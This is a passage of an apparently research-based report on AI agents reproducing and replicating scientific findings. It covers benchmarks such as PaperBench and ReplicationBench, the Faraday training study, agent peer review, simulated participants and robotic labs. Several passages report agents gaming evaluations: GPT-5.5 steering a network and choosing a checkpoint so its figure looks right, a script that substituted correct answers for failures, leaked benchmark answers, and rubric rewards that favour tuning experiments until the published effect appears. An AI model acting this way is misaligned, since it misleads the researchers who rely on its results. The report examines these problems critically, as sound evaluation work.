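The result limits what a successful rebuild can show. If an agent can get the published effect from the abstract and the data alone, its success is not evidence that the methods section is adequate. A team could test the section by running the agent with and without it and checking whether including it brings the result closer to the published one.

### Correct or anchored

In the 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the agent's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the average of the human reanalyses. One worrying explanation is *anchoring*, in which an analyst drifts towards an answer they have already seen. Tests with SocSci-Repro-Bench showed that agents do take numbers from a paper when they can.

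Several findings suggest that the agent was not simply copying published results. It matched almost as many effect sizes when given only the abstract, which usually did not contain the relevant statistic. Telling it to be sceptical of the claim did not reduce the share of close matches (28%, against 24% with a neutral prompt). When Holtdirk and colleagues asked the model what it remembered about each paper, it claimed to know 14 of the 180 and recalled none of the effect sizes to within 0.20. They also found no copying in the agents' reasoning logs. They acknowledge that earlier exposure to a paper could still help a model choose the right variables.

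The weak correlation with the human results is also less informative than it looks, because a few extreme values can hide a real correlation among the rest. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two variables' spreads, so the slopes that Holtdirk and colleagues report imply that the human averages were more than twice as spread out as the published effects and nearly five times as spread out as the agent's. Yet about two-thirds of the human averages were within 0.20 of the published value, so a few extreme averages must account for most of the extra spread.

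The human analysts and the agent also had different tasks. The human results come from SCORE's robustness test, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), in which analysts could choose their own method. The agent was instructed to follow the paper's methods section. Holtdirk and colleagues therefore do not treat the agent's closer agreement with the published results as greater accuracy.

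A re-implementation is supposed to follow the paper's method, so anchoring on that method is harmless as long as nobody mistakes a match for independent support.

The real problem is anchoring on the published result, and a team could test for it by giving the agent a copy of the paper with altered numbers. If the published effect is 0.30 and the altered copy reports 0.60, an agent that does its own analysis should still get about 0.30. Hiding the numbers, as Kohler and colleagues did, is simpler when the aim is only to check a paper. But the wording of the task can also reveal the answer. Even with only the abstract, Holtdirk's agents knew the direction of the published effect because the claim stated it. A neutral question, such as "Do hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, fewer people or about the same number?", would remove that hint.

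## Replicating machine-learning and computational research

An AI agent can repeat an entire machine-learning experiment, such as training a model and measuring its accuracy, because every step runs on a computer, including the one that produces the data. To test a claim about voters or hormones, it needs data that people have collected. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI may already be able to filter out unreliable findings in theoretical and computational fields, because checking them takes no extra physical resources.

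Machine-learning researchers call this replication, but in this report's terms it is usually a re-implementation that also repeats the experiment on the same public data sets. Repeating the experiment still adds evidence, because training usually starts from random numbers and the results differ from run to run.

An agent may have only one GPU, the kind of chip used to train models, when the original study used hundreds. It then has to run a smaller version, and a mismatch with the published result may come only from the difference in scale. Papers also leave out details. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a researcher who tried to re-implement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone succeeded with 63.5% of them.

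### A tree of weighted requirements

A machine-learning paper can contain dozens of experiments, so a single yes-or-no verdict would hide most of what a replication attempt achieved. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) introduced a finer way to grade, in which each paper has a *rubric*, a tree of requirements. The OpenAI team built rubrics for 20 papers from a 2024 conference with the help of the original authors. The root of each tree is the whole paper, the main branches are its contributions, and each leaf is a narrow requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Each requirement is weighted by importance, not difficulty.

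Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats the standard one, and that one component of the method helps. This small invented rubric covers both claims:

| Branch | Requirement | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (weight 3) | The code implements the new method correctly | 1 | Yes |
| | Both methods have run on all three data sets | 1 | Yes |
| | The new method is more accurate on all three | 2 | No |
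| Component test (weight 1) | The code can run the method without the component | 1 | Yes |
| | Accuracy falls without the component | 1 | Yes |

The main comparison scores 2 of its 4 points, or 50%, and the component test scores 100%. The paper's score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

This attempt scores 62.5% without reproducing the paper's main result. Starace and colleagues deliberately give partial credit for correct code and completed runs so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. This helps measure agents, but someone checking a paper's claims should look at the result requirements separately.

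### PaperBench's judge and its scores

In PaperBench, the agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric or the authors' code. It must submit a script that regenerates the results. Starace and colleagues run the script on a fresh computer, which helps them distinguish calculated results from numbers the agent typed in. An LLM judge then marks each leaf of the rubric as met or unmet.

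PaperBench tested several AI judges on five partial replications that people had already graded. The chosen judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right about 83% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. It cost about $66 to grade each attempt, which would have taken an expert tens of hours. Getting one rubric item in six wrong matters little if the errors are random, because they mostly cancel out over hundreds of items. But a judge that tends to accept plausible-looking code would inflate every score.

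The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, but 24.4% in a scaffold that stopped it from finishing early. Ten of the 646 runs used a forbidden source, such as the authors' code, and scored zero. These scores date from April 2025, so they are an early baseline and don't measure what current agents can do.

The team also asked people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs to attempt some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Skilled people also fall far short of 100% in that time, so a low score is poor evidence against a paper.

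### Grading numbers and findings

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the paper. A program, rather than an LLM judge, checks each number against the published value within a tolerance that the authors set, much as Kohler and colleagues graded rebuilt tables cell by cell. An easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). A harder one is to find three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses and give three numbers for each. All nine must be right, so an agent that got each number right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 39% of the time.

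The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 22%. Every model did much better when Ye and colleagues counted only its best attempt, so the agents could do many of the tasks but not reliably. Comparing numbers doesn't show how an agent obtained them, and Ye and colleagues also had experts read some of the agents' logs to look for guesses and workarounds.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover established findings, mostly about how language models behave, by running their own experiments. On the 30 core tasks, the best agents scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and their results varied widely between runs.

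### Removing a figure from a paper

PaperBench's rubrics took people several weeks per paper to write. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the company Inherent (2026) had a language model write rubrics instead, which made rubric grading practical for training as well as testing.

Replica is a set of 310 tasks made from 100 well-known papers from 1990 to 2026, some on machine learning and others on its use in science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed but its caption left in. It has one hour and a seventh of a GPU to produce the figure by running the experiment. Many of the original experiments are too large for this, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the claim.

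Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, which keeps the rubric from depending on details such as exact values and axis ranges. The rubrics cover five questions:

- How closely does the new figure resemble the original?
- How well does it support the paper's claim?
- Does the code carry out the experiment that the paper describes?
- Did the agent use its computing budget well?
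- Did it follow the rules and avoid cheating?

For example, one figure in a statistics paper from 2000 shows that a method called boosting recovers the same symmetrical, U-shaped curve for each of ten variables. A replication gets full marks for this claim if all ten curves clearly have that shape, and half marks if only some do. It gets no marks if the curves are flat or very different from one another and the agent doesn't acknowledge the problem.

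The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It has ten minutes to examine the code, the agent's log and the original figure, and it can re-run the code. It scores each question from 0 to 1, and the average is the score for the attempt.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Falck and colleagues compared this judge with a simpler one that had the same instructions for every task. They chose ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most and had 19 experts rank six attempts at each task they took on. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, tau converts directly into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order:

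| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the simpler judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge is much more consistent than people, but it agrees with them only a little more often than chance. Agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher, since Falck and colleagues picked these ten tasks because they were disputed. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair of attempts, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly more than half (p = .109). Inherent's summary, also called *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), presents the human study as validating that the judge captures experts' research taste, but the data support the judge's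 consistency much better than that claim.

### How Faraday learned

Falck and colleagues used the judge's scores to train an agent called Faraday. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, a publicly available model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training. Faraday plans the experiments and hands the programming to a far larger model, GPT-5.5, in Codex.

Faraday's training used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns high scores more likely. At each training step, Faraday tried ten tasks eight times each, and the judge scored every attempt. The training compared each score with the average of the other seven attempts at the same task. If one attempt scored 0.70 and the others averaged 0.55, Faraday became more likely to repeat the choices it had made in that attempt.

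Training took 659 steps. Faraday began with 30-minute tasks and a cheaper coding model, then moved to one-hour tasks and GPT-5.5 at step 383. In the later stages, the judge scored each attempt three times to reduce noise and estimated how much each of Faraday's actions had contributed. When Falck and colleagues spread the credit evenly instead, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

### Faraday's lead over larger models

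Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. The 68 tasks from other sciences, which Falck and colleagues held out of training, give a fairer comparison. Faraday beat both models on 60% of them, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The team also rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times in response to the judge's feedback, but its scores barely improved.

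However, even the held-out scores come from the judge used to train Faraday. The independent evidence is a second study, in which 11 experts blindly ranked attempts from all three agents. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, against about 14 expected by chance. But Falck and colleagues included only cases where the judge had rated Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 points above both rivals', and they acknowledge that the study doesn't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

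They also inspected the tasks with the largest gaps. One came from a 2002 paper in which a neural network learns to produce regular pulses. Training failed at first for both GPT-5.5 and Faraday. GPT-5.5 then steered the network towards the pulses through its starting values and extra training goals, and picked a saved version that showed the right pattern. GPT-5.5's figure could therefore look right without showing that a network can learn the task. Faraday's coding assistant tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

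### Rewarding results that look like the original

Two of the five scores, for resemblance and for the claim, depend on agreement with the published result. In an invented example, a careful agent runs the right experiment, finds no effect, and scores 0.3 for resemblance, 0.2 for the claim and 1 on everything else, an average of 0.70. Another agent adjusts its experiment until the effect appears and scores 1 for resemblance, 1 for the claim, 0.6 for the method, 0.9 for effort and 0.5 for integrity, an average of 0.80. Training on such scores would teach an agent to adjust its experiments until they produce the published effect.

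The rubrics offer some protection. The ones Falck and colleagues publish can give full marks for the claim to an attempt that mostly matches the paper and admits where it doesn't, and one also allows for a mismatch caused by the smaller scale. None of them clearly rewards an agent for finding that the claim is false. Falck and colleagues limited the problem by choosing well-regarded papers, and say that a larger set of tasks would need judges that recognise results that don't replicate and agents that report them honestly. Someone checking papers most needs an agent that can recognise and report such results, but an agent that trains only on sound papers gets little practice at this.

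One of their tests comes close to measuring the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two altered versions of a figure from each of ten papers, one with a different data set and one with a different claim, usually the opposite of the original. For example, a well-known paper on the Adam training algorithm reports that one correction step matters, but in the altered version training goes just as well without it. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 versions, and Falck and colleagues cautiously suggest that Faraday "innovates better" in a weak sense.

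A high score on a reversed claim could be a bad sign in an agent meant to check claims. If the original claim is true, a fair experiment should usually contradict the reversed one. Faraday may have found conditions in which the reversed claim holds, or it may have distorted the experiment to support it, and the scores don't show which. It would be more useful to know how often Faraday reported that the reversed claim had failed.

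Faraday's failure to replicate a result is not evidence against the paper either. Falck and colleagues say Faraday failed to replicate several results they are confident the original researchers obtained rigorously.

### When 936 agents checked one another

LLM judges can also review research. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues, 936 agents produced 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over twelve weeks. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, counts 35 laboratories whose human staff ran the agents. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, the staff supplied hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

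The agents checked well when they worked from code and output files. Some recomputed headline findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. This confirmed that the numbers matched the files, but not that the agents would have caught an error. There is more direct evidence that agents can find errors by reading code. One agent, the editor of an agent-run journal, read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious flaw in each. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

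Agents that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so the objection did little to distinguish faulty drafts from corrected ones. Another editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The reviewers' ratings were therefore only a rough guide to how serious a problem was.

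Agents were also poor at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented it as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on their access to a model and described them as a "collapse" in performance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* similarly reports that agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical faults but missed problems of interpretation and context.

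Adding more AI reviewers may not fix this. In a December 2026 study of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues combined reviews from eight models. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that the eight together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. The study compared the models with human reviewers, who also make mistakes, but the result adds to the concern that a second AI checker may repeat the first one's errors.

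Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the 936 agents produced more rigorous research than people. That finding comes from two Gemini models, which rated 202 of the agents' studies about two points higher for rigour, on a ten-point scale, than similar human preprints. Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Both Gemini judges also read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges that Ahmad and colleagues tested failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled.

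## Testing a claim on new data

An agent can produce new data for a claim about machine learning by running the experiment again. A claim about voters, share prices or cancer cells needs a second set of observations. These may already exist in an archive, or researchers may have to recruit people or grow cells. Agents can do most of the work when the data are archived, a good part of it when participants are recruited online, and much less in a laboratory.

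### Later years of the same data

The easiest new data to get are often more years of the data the original paper used. Many claims in finance rest on databases of share prices and company accounts that keep growing. If a paper studied 1990 to 2010, a checker can run the same analysis on 2011 to 2025 with few new decisions.

According to Schwartz and colleagues, Muravyev (2026) used a language-model pipeline to rebuild the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals, starting from the underlying databases instead of the authors' files. The pipeline then re-estimated 1,005 of those results on data from after the original sample period, covering about six times as many papers as SCORE replicated. Schwartz and colleagues cite the project for its size and don't report how many results held up.

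In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff re-tested 97 published patterns that seemed to predict share returns. An investor following them would have earned 26% less between the end of the original sample and publication than in the original sample, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% as the most that statistical flukes could explain, and attributed the further drop to investors who read the papers and traded on the patterns until the profits shrank. A claim about the 1990s can therefore be true and still fail on data from the 2020s, so a checker should report results from before and after publication separately.

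Later samples also tend to be shorter. Suppose a pattern's estimate is three times its standard error over 20 years. If the pattern doesn't change, the next five years will on average give an estimate only 1.5 times its standard error, and the estimate will be statistically significant about a third of the time.

### Separating a failed claim from a failed build

*Guardrails Make the Researcher*, from Quantpedia, a company that sells research on trading strategies, describes an agent that re-tested nine published patterns in US share returns. The data included companies that had since gone bankrupt or left the stock market, because leaving them out makes past returns look too good. None of the nine patterns held up, though one had seemed to until a check showed an error in how the agent had constructed it. People chose the papers, the time windows and the rules for passing.

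Such errors are hard to spot because nobody has published a correct number for the later years. The agent should therefore first reproduce the published result for the original years. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* shows how often this step fails. Gao and Xiao's agents worked mostly from the source databases and reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates (42%). An estimate counted as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of .10 or less and a size close to the published one. The agents did much better when they found the authors' data or code, but they found either for only 20 of 324 papers.

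In an invented example, a team skips this step and has an agent test 100 claims, half of which hold in later years. The agent builds 60 of the analyses correctly, and half of those 60 claims hold. The other 40 analyses never find an effect. The agent therefore records 30 successes and 70 failures, and 20 of the failures are claims that hold. Counting only the 60 correct analyses gives 30 successes out of 60, which is the right rate. In practice, claims whose analyses an agent can rebuild probably hold more often than the rest, so the rate among them will be somewhat too high.

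Once the code reproduces the published result on the original years, the team should freeze it and run it on the later years. Otherwise the agent can keep adjusting the analysis after seeing the new result.

Agents make many mistakes when they have no published answer to compare with. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied 1,000 AI-written economics papers, according to *The Economist*, which Cowen quotes. Their AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of the papers and found none free of errors. Some of the reported errors are probably false alarms, but a team would be unwise to trust a result on new data that only one agent has produced.

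### Getting hold of the data

Lack of access to data stops more of these checks than programming problems do. Gao and Xiao considered 620 entries for papers that study the effects of events such as new trading rules. They dropped 228 because they could not get the data and 66 because the paper had no usable estimate. About half of the 228 needed restricted, proprietary or hand-collected data. The data for the rest existed, but Gao and Xiao did not have them. An agent can't sign a licence agreement or persuade a company to share its records.

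Finding a suitable archive is also difficult, and the agents in ReplicatorBench missed most of the sources that human teams had used. Gao and Xiao's agents replaced at least one original source for 77 of the 324 papers they completed. Even the same database may have changed, because providers revise old entries. Gao and Xiao's agents used 2026 versions of data that the original authors had downloaded years earlier.

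Survey questions can also change between rounds. An agent testing whether losing a job makes people less likely to vote could use the next few rounds of the original paper's survey. But if new wording in the voting question mentioned that many people don't manage to vote, more nonvoters would admit that they hadn't voted. The agent would have to read the questionnaires as well as the data file to notice this, and people should check that it has read them.

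### Archive data and new data in SCORE

SCORE is the best evidence on whether existing data give a worse test than newly collected data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compares the two:

| | Newly collected data | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Papers replicated | 98 | 66 |
| Significant again, same pattern | 47.8% | 51.4% |
| Effect smaller than the original | 86.8% | 70.0% |
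| Average power to detect the original effect | 97.3% | 86.8% |

The success rate for new data was 0.93 times the rate for existing data, but the interval is wide, from 0.65 to 1.34. The rate for new data could therefore be anywhere from about a third lower to about a third higher.

The two groups also cover different claims, because replications in education and sociology mostly used existing data. No team tested the same claims on both new and existing data, which would be a cleaner comparison. The existing data sets had less power on average, so some of the replications that failed on them may have missed small, real effects.

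Still, SCORE's results don't suggest that archival data provide a weaker test than newly collected data. It makes sense to look for archival data first, since an agent can do much more of the work with them. But they can test only relationships that someone has already measured, so replicating many experiments requires new participants.

### Recruiting people online

Agents have already run studies with real participants. *Virtuous Machines* (Wehr et al., 2025) describes a system of agents that designed three psychology studies, on visual working memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The system collected new data online from 288 people, worked on the analysis in coding sessions of more than eight hours, and wrote up the results. Wehr and colleagues judged its methods comparable to those of experienced researchers but found its theoretical interpretation weaker.

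These were new studies, not replications. Replication requires less of an agent, because the hypothesis, task and measure come from the original study. The agent has to turn the plan into a working questionnaire, post it on a recruitment site, apply the plan's rules for excluding people and run the analysis. Each of these steps takes place on a computer and leaves a record that someone can inspect.

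People have to take responsibility for the rest. An ethics board approves a study plan from a named researcher, who is responsible for consent, privacy and any harm. Someone has to hold the account that pays participants, reply to their complaints and decide whether to stop a study that upsets them. If the original materials are missing, the team may need to request them from the authors, who may be more willing to help a colleague than an unfamiliar agent.

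Paying participants can cost less than the staff time that agents would save. At $12 an hour, a five-minute study pays each participant $1, so the 1,047 people needed to detect a correlation of 0.10 would cost about $1,050, plus the recruitment site's fees. A study that needs several visits or a rare group, such as surgeons, would cost far more.

Some online participants may not be people. In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks used to catch careless participants. Such respondents can bias a replication in either direction. If a fifth of the respondents are programs that answer the same way in both groups, a true effect of d = 0.30 will look like about 0.24. But if the programs recognise a famous experiment and give answers that match the published result, they can make a false claim appear to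 replicate. An AI agent that runs the study without human involvement could miss this, so the plan should say how the team will verify that participants are human.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants. They describe the experiment to a model, often telling it to answer as a person of a certain age or background, and repeat this many times to make up a sample. *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper* (2025) discusses an early example by John Horton (2023), whose simulated participants reproduced several results from behavioural economics, including a preference for keeping things as they are.

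The same year, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai tried to reproduce four classic studies and succeeded with three, including Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. The fourth tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that people's guesses about a quantity vary widely but their average is close to the truth. The larger models mostly gave the exact answer, so their guesses varied little.

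In 2024, Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou ran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4 and reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions. But when the original study had found no effect, the simulation still gave a significant result 71.6% of the time. That is close to the 76% rate for main effects, so a simulated success here gives very little information about whether people would show the effect.

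In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better set-up would help. They rebuilt 12 well-known studies, covering more than 6,000 trials, and ran them on ten models. Language models extracted the materials and wrote the code, and human reviewers checked the choice of studies and the extracted details. Each model took part with one of four designs: no instructions about who it was, an instruction to play a participant, a demographic profile, or a detailed life story.

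They measured agreement in two ways. The first, the *Probability Alignment Score*, estimates the chance that the simulation and the human study support the same conclusion. It converts the strength of the evidence for an effect in each into a probability. If the human data make an effect 95% probable and the simulated data make it 80% probable, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. If the human data make an effect 50% probable, the score is 0.5 whatever the simulation's result, so an inconclusive human study does not favor or penalize the simulation.

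The *Effect Consistency Score* also compares effect sizes. Suppose people show effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three tests, and the simulation gives double each time. An ordinary correlation would be 1, but this score is only about 0.4 because every simulated effect is too large.

Liu and colleagues found limited and inconsistent agreement between simulated participants and people. The simulated participants' behaviour tended to cluster at two extremes, whereas people's behaviour had a single peak. The choice of design greatly affected the match, and adding detail did not steadily improve it. Neither larger models nor combinations of several models were reliably better.

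All 12 studies had already been independently replicated. The benchmark therefore measures how well simulations reproduce findings that are probably true, but doesn't test whether they would reject false ones. Cui, Li and Zhou's results on null findings are more relevant to that question, although they come from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

### Why a simulated match is not a replication

A simulation that agreed with people much more often would still not be a replication, because the claim is about people and no people were observed. The model's training text may also include the original paper, textbook summaries of it and thousands of discussions of similar findings, so its answers are not independent of the published result. SCORE excluded replications that mixed old data with new for a similar reason, and it accepted only claims based on non-simulated human data.

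Statistical significance also means little in a simulation, since the researcher can add participants at almost no cost. A trivial difference of d = 0.02 is far from significant with 200 simulated people per group, but with 50,000 per group it gives a p-value of about .002. The researcher also chooses the model and the instructions. Ten models and four designs make 40 versions of each study, and reporting only the version that matches shows very little.

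We learn just as little about the original claim from a mismatch. People may show an effect because they get tired, misremember or care what others think of them, and a model may do none of these.

Simulation is much more useful before a replication begins. A team can give its instructions to 20 simulated participants and ask each to explain the task in its own words. If several explanations describe a high rating as disapproval, some people will probably misunderstand the scale too. A trial run can also show that a question never appears, that both groups see the same text, or that the saved file doesn't record who was in which group. Finding these faults after paying 1,000 people would be expensive.

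Rebuilding the study for a simulation can also reveal what the paper leaves out. The first agent in HumanStudy-Bench lists problems such as missing statistical details, and a person then reviews the list. A replication team could use a similar list to ask the original authors about the gaps. The team still needs a pilot with real people, because simulated participants don't get bored or press the wrong key.

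Simulated answers might also help to decide which experiments to run first, but they are forecasts and can't replace the experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues) appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones but were often too large.

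### The robot scientist Eve

Testing laboratory claims takes physical work that a language model cannot do on its own. Eve is a robotic laboratory system that Ross King and colleagues originally built to search for drugs. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Katherine Roper, King and colleagues (2022) used Eve to test published statements about breast cancer.

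The researchers started with 12,260 papers. Software searched the text for statements that seemed to report an experimental result showing that a drug changes how active a gene is in breast cancer. The researchers selected 74 of these statements that were of high biomedical interest. Two teams of people then used Eve to test them on two types of breast cancer cell, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231.

Roper and colleagues found significant evidence that 43 of the 74 results (58%) were repeatable, meaning they came out again in the same laboratory under the same conditions. Only 22 (30%) showed significant evidence of holding up for different people or under different conditions. Both tests count as replication in the sense used here because they were done on new cells.

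The other 52 statements are not all false. A sentence that software extracts from a paper may leave out the dose, the timing or the cell type. For example, MCF7 cells have receptors for the hormone oestrogen and MDA-MB-231 cells lack them, so a drug that acts through those receptors should affect only the MCF7 cells. An agent that reads the full paper could record these conditions before the test, which Eve's text search was not built to do.

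Roper and colleagues called the process semi-automated. People still chose the statements and ran the machine. No robot test of published claims on a similar scale appears to have followed by early December 2026. The best-known automated laboratories have instead looked for new materials and drugs.

One of those laboratories, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. In 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Part of the problem was that its software had misread the X-ray patterns that identify a compound. A robot's conclusions need checking because a robot that replicates a published experiment could make the same mistake and wrongly report that it had made the substance.

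### Cells, reagents and skill

Papers rarely describe a laboratory experiment well enough for anyone to repeat it. The cancer biology project led by Errington had to ask the original authors for details on all 193 experiments it planned to repeat. For 32% of the experiments, the authors didn't reply or gave no help. Once work began, two-thirds of the plans needed changes. An agent could write to authors and track their replies, but it can't obtain details that they have lost or won't share.

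Living cells can change while keeping the same name. In 2018 Uri Ben-David and colleagues tested 321 cancer drugs on 27 strains of MCF7, one of the cell types that Eve used. At least three-quarters of the drugs that strongly inhibited some strains had no effect on others. Two laboratories can therefore follow the same instructions on cells with the same name and get opposite results. Antibodies, which researchers use to detect particular proteins, cause similar trouble when they bind to the wrong protein. A robot's precise handling does not correct either problem, so a team should test the cells and antibodies before it tests the claim.

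Written methods leave out much laboratory skill. In 2014 William Hines, Mina Bissell and colleagues described how two experienced laboratories, one in Berkeley and one in Boston, could not match each other's results when sorting cells from breast tissue. They eventually traced the difference to a detail neither had thought important. One laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously to break it up, while the other rocked it gently for much longer.

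Automation could help because a machine needs an exact speed and duration for every step and can record both, which leaves fewer details to guess when someone repeats the experiment. But most published experiments predate such records, and the researchers' habits are hard to recover.

Cost limits the choice of claims as well. A robotic laboratory is expensive to build and set up, but once it can measure gene activity in small wells of cells, each additional test of that kind costs relatively little. Such a laboratory suits short, uniform statements like Eve's 74. An experiment that follows tumours in mice for months needs animals, a licence, trained staff and its own ethics review, and using an agent to plan it and analyse the results saves only a small part of that expense.

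## Judging whether a replication succeeded

Whether a replication counts as a success depends heavily on the rule used to compare the new result with the original. SCORE applied 13 rules to largely the same replicated papers, and the share that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Not every rule could score every paper, but that explains little of the spread, since two rules that each scored 157 papers passed 29% and 69% of them. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 such measures in use or proposed. They conclude that none is best in general, because each suits a different research question.

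### One pair of results under nine rules

Suppose a study of 100 people reported a correlation of r = 0.25, and a replication with 1,000 people found r = 0.10. The correlations are the median effects in SCORE's original and replicated papers, but the sample sizes are invented. On Fisher's z scale, used earlier for planning sample sizes, the original estimate is 0.255 (standard error 0.102) and the replication estimate is 0.100 (standard error 0.032).

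One rule counts a replication as successful if its estimate is statistically significant and has the same sign as the original. This replication passes because its estimate is 3.2 standard errors above zero (p = .002) and the original estimate was also positive. Of the 49 large replication projects that Heyard and colleagues reviewed, 32 used a rule based on statistical significance.

One test is whether one study's estimate falls inside the other's confidence interval. The replication passes when its estimate of 0.10 is compared with the original's 95% confidence interval (0.06 to 0.43), but fails when the original's estimate of 0.25 is compared with the replication's interval (0.04 to 0.16). Each version treats one of the two estimates as if it were exact.

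The *prediction interval* allows for error in both studies. The standard error of the difference between them is √(0.102² + 0.032²), or about 0.106, so the interval is 0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.106. This is 0.05 to 0.43 when converted back to correlations. If both studies measured the same effect, the replication's result would fall outside this interval only one time in twenty. It falls inside, so the replication passes.

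The small-telescopes test uses the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, here a correlation of about 0.15. The replication estimate is significantly below that (one-sided p = .04), so the replication fails the test. An effect this small may well exist, but the original study of 100 people was too small to detect it reliably. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes the method as two tests, whether the new effect is significant and whether the original study could have detected it. This replication passes the first and fails the second, so the result is mixed.

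The simplest meta-analysis averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the larger study: (97 × 0.255 + 997 × 0.100) ÷ 1,094 = 0.114, or r = 0.11. The pooled estimate is 3.8 standard errors above zero, so it passes.

*Bayes factors.* A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The *replication Bayes factor* compares the effect suggested by the original study, including its uncertainty, with no effect. Here the new data are about 16 times more probable under the first, so the replication passes. A *default* Bayes factor ignores the original estimate and uses a generic spread of possible effects. Here it is between about 4 and 10, depending on how wide that spread is. SCORE required more than 10, so the replication fails, though only narrowly at the top of that range.

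*Sceptical p-value.* *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (Held, 2018) proposes imagining a sceptic who expects effects near zero and is just sceptical enough to find the original study unconvincing. Here, the sceptic would expect a correlation between −0.24 and 0.24. The replication estimate of 0.10 is well within that range, so it gives the sceptic no reason to change their mind. The sceptical p-value is the strictest threshold at which the replication would still contradict such a sceptic. Here it is .085, above the usual one-sided threshold of .025, so the replication fails this test.

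Statisticians have since recalibrated the sceptical p-value twice. One version gives .041, which fails, and the other gives about .005, which passes. Micheloud, Balabdaoui and Held (2022), in *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value*, designed the later version so that when there is no true effect, only one in 1,600 pairs of studies passes, the same rate as when both studies must be significant. A plan that names "the sceptical p-value" without saying which version therefore doesn't determine whether the replication succeeded.

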